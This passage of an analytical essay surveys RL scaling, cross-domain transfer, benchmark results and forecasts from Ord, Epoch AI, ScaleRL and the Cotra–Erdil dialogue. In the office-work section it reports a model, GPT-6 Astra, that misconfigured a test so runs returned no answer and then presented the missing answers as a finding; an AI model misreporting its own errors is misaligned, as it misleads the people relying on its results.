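Ord's own summary is that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training.

A score carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 64 tries, about the lowest rate some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, a score carries only 0.12 bits on average, because failure is nearly certain in advance.

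Ord suspects that breadth suffers most under RL. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody at the lab had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a model that improved on one benchmark had usually improved in many untested areas too. RL can greatly improve a model on the tasks a lab selects, but Ord hypothesizes that it provides too little information to improve much else, and that new models will therefore less often surprise their developers with unplanned abilities.

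This is close to the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues expect. They could answer that labs chose too few tasks, and that thousands of environments would leave fewer areas untrained. But if a model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 month-long projects, it receives only 160,000 scores, which total 20 kilobytes at one bit each.

Ord gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on the argument. His numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A grader can also award partial credit. Replication training would suit partial credit well, because a grader could run both programs on thousands of inputs and count the matches, although Barnett and colleagues describe an all-or-nothing test. Finally, some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion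 board.

DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, which is less than a megabyte. During that training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The most likely explanation is that pre-training had already supplied most of the necessary mathematics and RL taught the model to use it. This amount of information can redirect skills that a model already has, but it probably can't build a broad new set of them. Ord's objection is therefore much stronger against RL as a source of new general skills than as a way to bring out existing ones.

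### What more RL compute buys

Ord also estimated how quickly performance rises with RL compute. He concluded that RL compute must grow about 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which is the processing a model does while answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from February 2026, explains that the figure comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME over roughly a 100-fold range of compute:

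- More inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase.
- More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

The RL line is about half as steep, so the same 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two. (Ord gets four by rounding the slope to exactly half. Dividing 60 by 16.5 gives 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,000-fold.) He found similar patterns in OpenAI's results for o3 and GPT-5.

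Epoch AI recommends taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt" because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If a lab could double the slope on OpenAI's chart, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total, and that labs have probably become more efficient since then.

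In its reply, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more inference is often cheaper. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs, which cost money every time someone runs the model. But it doubts that this cost will last. By its rough estimate, the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in other uses.

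Epoch AI is more convincing about the number, since two unlabeled charts from one company can't establish a general rate. The argument from falling prices is weaker when applied to transfer. Lower prices make an existing skill cheaper to use, but they don't show that RL in one domain produces skill in another. The evidence on both sides is also mostly about mathematics and code, which labs trained on directly.

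RL's low information rate can explain its shallow slope only if its disadvantage relative to pre-training grows during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same information, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale. The disadvantage could grow, because attempts tend to get longer as training goes on, as they did for R1, and each score then takes more compute.

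### Forecasting RL from smaller runs

The faster method in Epoch AI's example is ScaleRL, from a study led by researchers at Meta. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether small RL runs can predict the results of large ones. They held out 1,000 problems from a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, trained models on the rest, and tracked the pass rate, which is the average share of successful attempts at the held-out problems.

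The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid gains, then a plateau:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

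In one set of experiments, B for ScaleRL was about 2. With that value, the model makes the following share of its total possible gain:

| RL compute | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 1% |
| Half of C_mid | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| Twice C_mid | 80% |
| 10 times C_mid | 99% |

So nearly all the improvement happens within a 100-fold range of compute. A straight line like Ord's can fit the middle of such a curve but will be badly wrong at either end.

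Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters and correctly predicted its pass rate at 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 45,000. They estimated the error in the curve's ceiling at about 0.02 from three repeats of a smaller run.

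These runs are small compared with GPT-4. Each NVIDIA GB200 chip can do about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 GPU-hours at full speed is about 9e23 FLOP, less than 5% of GPT-4 scale. Real runs achieve much less than full speed. The forecasts also extended only two or three times beyond the fitted data, while a lab using these results to plan a GPT-4-scale RL run would have to extrapolate at least 20-fold.

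Some choices raised the performance ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer attempts and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a method that looks best in a short run can do worse in a long one. Model size also mattered a great deal, and Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

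The plateau gives Barnett and colleagues some support. The formula describes one model on one set of tasks, and once the curve has flattened, further passes over the same problems barely improve performance. Adding tasks is an obvious remedy, but Khatri and colleagues did not test whether a larger or more varied set raises the ceiling. Their study also complicates Barnett and colleagues' estimate, because it added compute through more passes over the same problems, which the task-time calculation rules out by fixing the number of epochs.

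The S-curves also do not predict transfer. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME rose too, but AIME is also a mathematics test. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, it improved predictably at both, but it had practiced both. In runs with small batches, performance on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising, so a lab that watched only the S-curve would have missed the stall. Khatri and colleagues left a full study of generalization to others.

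*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examined how to divide compute between more problems and more attempts at each. It found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with available compute and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model, the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. Developers who follow this will make more attempts per problem in larger runs, so they will need fewer tasks than the fixed ratio implies. Khatri and colleagues had found that anything from 8 to 32 attempts per problem worked about equally well when the total number of attempts stayed the same, but they expected clearer differences in much larger batches.

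In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of the two stages. A model's pre-training loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during RL. The best share of the training budget to use for RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

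That fits the expectation that RL will take a growing share of training, but it also means RL's returns depend on the pre-training before it. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. In the main chess experiments, the largest pre-training budget was 6.5e19 FLOP, about 300,000 times less than GPT-4 scale, and every puzzle came from one narrow domain.

The S-curve was also impractical for Shen and colleagues because most of their runs ended before the plateau, and the early part of a curve doesn't show how high it will go. They fitted a straight line instead, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. The line can be used to forecast the next stretch of training, but not to predict where the gains will stop, which a lab needs to know before starting a run many times larger.

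Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two video-game environments across a hundredfold range of compute, much further than the ScaleRL forecasts reached. But in one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

Forecasts across domains are less dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, in one case adding 5,000 coding problems. They fitted S-curves and straight lines to the early results, then compared these with performance later in training. The curves' accuracy varied with the mix of training problems and the test domain.

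## The view that transfer will stay weak, and what newer models show

The two views so far expect transfer to improve, either with more pre-training or with more varied tasks. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil both doubted that transfer would improve much within a few years, but disagreed about how much this mattered. Erdil thought weak transfer would keep AI from replacing people at most tasks, even after a training run of 1e30 FLOP, 50,000 times GPT-4 scale. Cotra thought developers could do without strong transfer by training models directly on the work they wanted done.

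Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

### Human generality and specialist skill

Cotra started from the fact that people evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, yet the same genes now produce brains that can design rockets and run companies. She thought language models generalized further than skeptics had expected in 2020, and that larger ones generalized further still, but she saw nothing close to this "savannah-to-boardroom" generalization.

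Part of Cotra's evidence was how models learn from their prompts. GPT-3 could translate an English sentence into French after seeing a few examples, but it already knew both languages from pre-training and learned from the examples only that the task was translation. GPT-4 was better, and people could teach it new games, although it may have known some of them already. Cotra still considered this kind of learning well below human level, while some of the models' other skills, such as coding, were often superhuman.

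She expected models to resemble grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. A model trained heavily on code would have good instincts for coding, but it would not quickly learn to catch antelope if given a body. A Stone Age baby brought to the present, by contrast, could learn to code.

Cotra saw this as an inconvenience rather than a barrier. Pre-training gives a model a lot of knowledge about human disciplines, so it has less to learn on the job. Developers can also have it write down lessons from its experience and look them up later. Most importantly, they can train it on exactly the work they need. She had in mind AI research, which a specialist model could greatly speed up without being good at much else. She expected weak transfer to leave "awkward gaps" that would take larger models or more engineering to fill.

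Erdil took the gaps more seriously. He expected the largest training runs to reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years, after which supply limits would slow growth. He expected the resulting models to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others. They might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complex code that ran badly, or be poor at judging which research directions were promising. His example at the time was GPT-4, which reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

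That example is weak evidence about transfer. Erdil noted that the full solution to tic-tac-toe could well have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model may have failed to use something it had already seen. Text is also an awkward way to represent a board. Erdil was also not very confident in his view. He gave even odds that compute-based forecasting captured most of what mattered, and said that if it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra about remote jobs. Cotra gave a 15% chance to a future like the one he described or a slower one.

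Their disagreement affects compute estimates because, if transfer is weak, developers have to train again in every domain. In Cotra's view, a lab can start with the few domains that matter most for AI research. In Erdil's view, the economy contains a very large number of domains, and models will keep failing in domains they weren't trained for. Erdil had become more hopeful about a remedy by 2025, when he co-wrote Mechanize's forecast about training across thousands of environments.

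### The unseen-game test

The dialogue also produced a test that would change minds. Developers would use RL to train a system to learn new video games, with each round using a game it has never seen and its score as the reward. All the training games would be platformers, point-and-click adventures or visual novels. The developers would then give the system a first-person shooter and see whether it becomes decent after about an hour of play.

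Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially toward Cotra's timelines. Strong transfer would move Cotra toward Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo didn't think the question was decisive, because he expected specialist models to accelerate AI research quickly anyway.

The result would mean little without knowing what the training games were like. Visual novels don't teach aiming or movement through a three-dimensional space, so a model that learned a shooter after playing only visual novels would have to rely on general skills, such as exploring, guessing the goal and learning from mistakes. A model that had already played fifty other shooters would need to learn little more than the controls and the map. The participants raised the idea of a scale of distance on which savannah to boardroom counts as 100, but they did not place any games on it.

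Pre-training complicates the test further, because a language model may have been trained on hundreds of guides to a game it has never played. A game is really unseen only if it was released after the model's training data was collected or was kept off the internet.

### Models trained to play games

Google DeepMind ran an easier version of this test. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Gemini Flash-Lite model fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing seven commercial video games and three research environments. The model sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pre-training data, which they found crucial for keeping its original skills, such as reasoning and dialogue. They then tested it in two games left out of the fine-tuning, ASKA and Minecraft, and it did better than its predecessor in both.

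Neither ASKA nor Minecraft is very far from the training set. ASKA is a Viking survival game, like Valheim, one of the seven training games. Its players gather resources, craft tools, build a village and fight, and the SIMA Team notes that many of these skills also appear in the other games. Minecraft is widely covered on the web, and the team chose it partly to see how much Gemini's existing knowledge would help. The team also tried The Gunk, a story-driven game that is less like the others, but assessed the results only qualitatively.

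SIMA 2 could also teach itself new skills in an unfamiliar world, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. Because this is direct training in the target environment, it supports Cotra's idea of working around weak transfer more than it shows that transfer is strong.

ByteDance used far more game data. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay, recordings of other AI agents, and mixed text and images, which is more than GPT-3's entire training set. The model came close to human performance on web games it had not seen, and it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at first-person shooters. So in 2025, general training had not made leading models as good at shooters as a model trained for games. Whether Game-TARS's shooter results show transfer depends on how many shooters were in its training data.

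General models have since improved quickly at some games. In Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, the best models now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). Six months earlier, general models had struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A specialist program is still much better at high difficulty levels. *Amber Eye*, by a hobbyist who goes by 8e9f, describes a program that learned the game from scratch on a desktop computer and won 90 of 100 runs at a top difficulty level. It played 13.8 million practice games in about a month. At an hour per game, a person would need almost 1,600 years to play that many. The program can also search through 262,000 positions before each move, so practice doesn't explain all of its advantage. But the number of games gives some idea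 of how much practice a skill can take when nothing transfers. The general models probably needed much less practice to reach their lower level, with help from the many guides that players have written.

### Interactive puzzles

The closest thing to the 2023 test is a set of puzzle games designed to be unlike anything a model has read about. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), released in March, has 135 turn-based games, some of them hidden from developers. The games have no instructions or language. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The games rely only on basic concepts that people share, and human testers could solve all of them.

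Early scores supported the skeptics. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that spring, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, a model had nearly solved the benchmark. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also covers ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of non-interactive puzzles.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
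|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September 21 | Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

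GPT-5.6's scores are a clear case of weak transfer. It solved more than nine in ten of the older puzzles but almost none of the interactive ones, which test similar basic concepts. Two months later, OpenAI's next model could solve both kinds.

Part of that jump probably comes from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the hidden games under two setups. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Its best score was 99.9% in the other setup, where it also kept its private reasoning from earlier turns. ARC Prize only began reporting both setups routinely after these runs, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% is most likely a standard score. If so, the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still about eight times as high.

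Cotra had suggested that models could make up for weak learning within a task by writing down lessons and looking them up. The standard setup works much like this, but even at the highest reasoning effort its score was 36 points below that of the setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available. In that second setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning effort. So by 2026 at least one model had become good at the kind of learning that Cotra had found so poor in 2023, though it did less well with notes alone.

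GPT-6 Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human testers played about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes per game, so Astra needed far less than an hour's worth of human play per game. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games.

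This easily meets the speed part of the 2023 test. Whether it meets the distance part is unclear, because OpenAI chose the training data and outsiders can't check which games it included. The puzzles are also easier than a shooter in one way, since moves have no time limit. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't consider the result proof of general intelligence.

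### Protein design and office work

Outside games, general models now do some work that used to need specialist systems. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins with only reasoning and code. In one task, the models designed small proteins to bind to a given target, as many drugs do. A partner company made 322 of the designs and found that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets.

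In that experiment, GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes, while specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a 19% success rate, but the experiments differed, so the comparison is rough. On a computer-scored test of building proteins around a fixed structure, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

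It is impressive that a general model gets this close, but it is less clear how far it had to transfer its skills. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), reports that the models combined knowledge of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and that memorization may have affected some of the benchmarks. Two of the five targets, PD-L1 and VEGF-A, are drug targets with a large scientific literature. The models were still weak at the closely related task of predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence.

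Models have done less well at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

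Some of the failures were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart. However, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could already do it well enough most of the time.

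When Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Whether a task has a clear measure of success may matter more than the distance between subjects. This could explain why a model can help design a working protein but can't copy a house style in a chart, even though the chart is probably closer to what it learned in pre-training. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. A protein designer can check many properties of a shape with code before anyone makes the protein. Tasks like that are also the easiest to turn into RL training, so Cotra's account of specialist models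 would predict this pattern.

Erdil's prediction about replacing people also looks reasonable for now, though the trend is against him. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and several stronger models have followed. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that one of them, Fable 5.2, seemed almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. But he still found important parts of many tasks where it fell well behind people.

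### Transfer or direct training?

Developers of frontier models mostly keep their training data secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so each of these successes has at least two explanations. A model that solves an unfamiliar puzzle may have learned to explore and reason in general, or its developer may have trained it on hundreds of similar puzzles. Both can produce the same score. But a model that learned general skills may need almost no extra training for the next domain, while one trained on similar puzzles will need another large set of tasks.

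Hiding the test games in ARC-AGI-3 only partly solves this. It keeps a model from memorizing solutions, but some of the benchmark's games are public, and a lab could build many more in the same format to train on. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes do train models for particular benchmarks. Models from three companies went from low scores to above 95% within eight months of the benchmark's release, which is consistent with such training.

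Other evidence points toward transfer. Astra had to work out rules that differed from game to game, and practice on similar puzzles would not have revealed them. The human testers had presumably played games before too. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller model, scored only 2.82%, nine days after Sonnet 5.5 reached 72.44%. If practice on similar puzzles were enough, one might expect the small model to have benefited more, unless Anthropic left the puzzles out of its training. The gap is consistent with the finding by Hernandez and colleagues that larger models get more out of pre-training. Most likely, labs trained on interactive puzzles of some kind, and the larger models learned a way of exploring that works on new ones. That would be transfer, but between tasks much more alike than visual novels and shooters.

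A developer could test whether training on games helps a model solve puzzles by training two copies, one without any games, and giving both the same hidden puzzles. Outsiders can't remove data from a finished model, so they can only look for tasks that no lab had much reason to train on. Epoch AI's internal work is a fairly good example. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on this work, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

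Even that gap is hard to interpret, because Fable 5.2 may be better at transfer or Anthropic may have trained it on more office work. The previous versions already differed across domains. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record in mathematics and led Fable 5.1 overall, but trailed it in software engineering. If skill transferred freely between the two fields, a lead in one would usually bring a lead in the other.

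## How far data from one domain replaces data from another

Researchers who train their own small models control the training data, so they can measure transfer directly. Hernandez and colleagues did this with English and Python. Others have since tried mathematics papers, medical scans, heart recordings and dozens of languages, and the amount of target data that general data can replace varies widely. One model made up half of its shortfall in a domain using about a fiftieth of the usual data. For another model and domain, unlimited further pre-training would help only as much as adding 17% more target data.

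### The transfer gap

The formula from the Python experiment has no term for the amount of pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a law that has one. (He later co-wrote the Mechanize forecast about RL environments.)

He used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. Its developers had trained it on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and saved copies along the way. Barnett took 15 of these checkpoints, from 256 training steps to 143,000. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, they span half a billion to 300 billion tokens. He fine-tuned each checkpoint on ten different amounts of data from each of five datasets, which made 750 runs, and stopped each run when it no longer improved. The datasets were:

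- mathematics papers newer than the Pile
- a statistics textbook, also newer than the Pile
- emails from the energy company Enron, which the Pile contains
- a fictional encyclopedia, in which GPT-3.5 wrote biographies of characters from a simulated fantasy world
- the genome of a house cat

The law, which Barnett borrowed from earlier work on images, is:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

- L is the loss on the target dataset.
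- p is the number of pre-training steps.
- f is the amount of fine-tuning data.
- A and α set how much loss comes from too little pre-training, and how fast it shrinks as pre-training continues.
- G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that would remain after unlimited pre-training.
- β sets how fast more target data lowers the loss.
- E is the irreducible loss.

Enough pre-training can replace target data entirely if G is zero, but a large G keeps the loss high until someone collects more target data.

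Barnett describes p as steps in some places and as tokens in others, but only steps fit his constants. For the mathematics papers, A × p^(−α) falls from 4.8 at the first checkpoint to 0.04 at the last if p counts steps. If p counted tokens, the term would already be below 0.0001 at the first checkpoint, and further pre-training would make no visible difference, whereas his charts show a large difference.

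The fitted constants therefore show what more pre-training could still do for this model. At the last checkpoint, the part of the loss above E would shrink by these shares if pre-training continued forever:

- mathematics papers: 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.166) ≈ 20%
- encyclopedia: 0.049 / (0.049 + 2.570) ≈ 2%

The last column below converts each share into an exchange rate, which is the increase in target data that would lower the loss as much as unlimited pre-training.

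| Target dataset | G | β | Share removed by unlimited pre-training | Equivalent increase in target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 20% | 40 times |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 18% | 3.4 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 7% | 1.8 times |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 2% | 1.17 times |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2% | 1.07 times |

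The 20% figure is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the mathematics papers' G runs from 0.00 to 0.17. At the bottom of that range, unlimited pre-training would remove all of the loss above E. For the encyclopedia, the interval is 2.34 to 3.05, which keeps the share at about 2%. The contrast between the two is therefore much better established than the figure for mathematics.

The reductions in loss are also closer than the percentages suggest. With the largest fine-tuning sets, unlimited pre-training would lower the loss by about 0.03 for the mathematics papers and 0.02 for the encyclopedia. The difference is in the remaining loss above the floor, which only more target data can remove and which is about 0.11 for the papers and 1.09 for the encyclopedia.

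The gap is small for the mathematics papers, probably because the Pile includes many older papers from the same online archive. If so, the result mostly shows that training on old mathematics papers helps a model predict new ones, which is transfer between very similar kinds of text. The Pile has no comparable text about the encyclopedia's invented world.

The cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, but this doesn't mean that training on English teaches a model about genetics. G measures the learnable loss that pre-training leaves behind, so it will also be small if there was little to learn in the first place. The genome has the highest irreducible loss of the five datasets, 2.677, which Barnett takes as a sign that it has little structure to learn. He compares it to a list of random digits, where a model only has to learn that any digit can come next, and can do so easily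 whatever it trained on before. Pre-training also had little benefit for the genome. Between the first and last checkpoints, the bracket fell by only 0.8, compared with 4.8 for the mathematics papers.

A specialized model trained on a whole genome might find more structure than Barnett's models did, because his fine-tuning sets were tiny. He lists their sizes as 10 to 1,100 tokens. These are all multiples of his batch size of 10, so they may count passages of up to 256 tokens instead, but even then the largest set would hold under 300,000 tokens. With so little data, it is hard to separate the loss that more data would remove from the loss that would remain regardless. On the encyclopedia, a version of the law without E, the term for that remaining loss, predicted the results of larger runs just as well.

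Barnett tested only one model size, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. He tried to include size in the law but couldn't do enough training runs. He speculates that the gap shrinks as models grow, which would make the table too pessimistic about models at GPT-4's scale.

### Putting a missing domain back

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* found that larger models benefited more from pre-training on English. Newer experiments don't always show the same pattern.

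*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) gives the most direct measurement of this substitution. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model that had all the documents and was equally good at other text. The researchers then continued the first model's training on the full collection. It closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch, so its general training had made each new token as effective as about 48 tokens in training from scratch.

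The same team trained 12 smaller models, with 20 million to 300 million parameters, without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the usual domain data, and that percentage showed no trend with model size. If the exponent of 0.38 from the Python experiment applied here, a model 15 times larger would have gained about 2.8 times as much from transfer. The two experiments measured transfer differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula as Hernandez and colleagues to models of heart recordings, and the exponent on model size was negative in all six tasks, meaning that smaller models saved relatively more data.

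The Rust experiment also shows that a model recovers accuracy on words faster than the ability to write working code. When the 7-billion-parameter model had closed half of the accuracy gap, only 18% of the Rust functions it wrote would compile, compared with 45% for the model trained on all the documents. After more training, the rates were 37% and 41%, respectively.

General training could help by making a model faster at learning anything, or by giving it knowledge that fits the new material. A test with capital cities favors the second explanation. A model starting from the final pre-training checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of countries and capitals as to learn the true one, compared with only 1.3 times as many for a model starting from scratch. The pre-trained model has presumably learned many things that fit with Paris being in France, and these don't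 help it learn a false list.

In 2022, DeepMind trained Gato, a single model that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. When DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on control tasks left out of its original training, that training helped only if it had included similar tasks.

As in the Python experiment, the saving shrinks as target data accumulates. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned after a fixed amount of general training with models trained only on the target. The fine-tuned models did better when target data was scarce, but the others gradually caught up. When general training grew along with the target data, the fine-tuned models could gain an advantage for a while, but further training on the target reduced it. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of 774 training runs in more than 400 languages,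 also finds points beyond which training a model for a language from scratch works better than fine-tuning a multilingual one.

### Mixtures, synergy and interference

Developers of large models mostly train on many domains at once, so they need to know what each one adds to the mixture. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, tested whether small runs can predict this. They trained language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on mixtures of seven sources, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The simpler of their two laws is:

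L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h₁ is the first domain's share of the mixture, and C₁ and γ₁ set how much that domain helps with the target. The last two terms are the usual penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens. The second term has the same role as Barnett's G, because it leaves some loss that neither a larger model nor more of the same mixture can remove. This can't hold for unlimited data, since an unlimited amount of a mixture that is one-tenth code contains unlimited code, so the formula describes only the range that the team tested.

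The law works well in that range. Shukor and colleagues used it to predict the loss of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.3% for one collection of web text, 1.2% for code and 2.1% for scientific papers. The 2.1% error matters because, if loss falls with compute as Kaplan and colleagues found, reducing loss by that much takes about 1.5 times the compute.

Their second law lets the value of each domain change with scale. It fitted the small runs better but predicted the larger ones worse for books, code and both collections of web text. This is evidence that the exchange rates between domains stay about the same from one billion parameters to seven billion, but it is weak because only one of the test runs used a 7-billion-parameter model. The mixtures used for fitting also gave every domain at least a tenth of the data, so we can infer little from them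 about what happens when a domain is missing.

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar approach to fine-tuning. It treats the effective data transferred as a power law in the amount of data from other domains, and adds this to the amount of data from the target domain.

Neither approach accounts for the possibility that data from two domains helps more together than separately. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such effects in 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. In their scaling law, each kind of data can change how fast performance improves as the dataset grows.

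The mixture mattered most for programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, model size and total tokens explained 41% of the variation between models. Adding the mixture raised this to 92%. In one family of models, the data exponent for HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code:

- with code, ten times the data cuts the data-dependent loss by 65%
- without code, ten times the data cuts it by 34%

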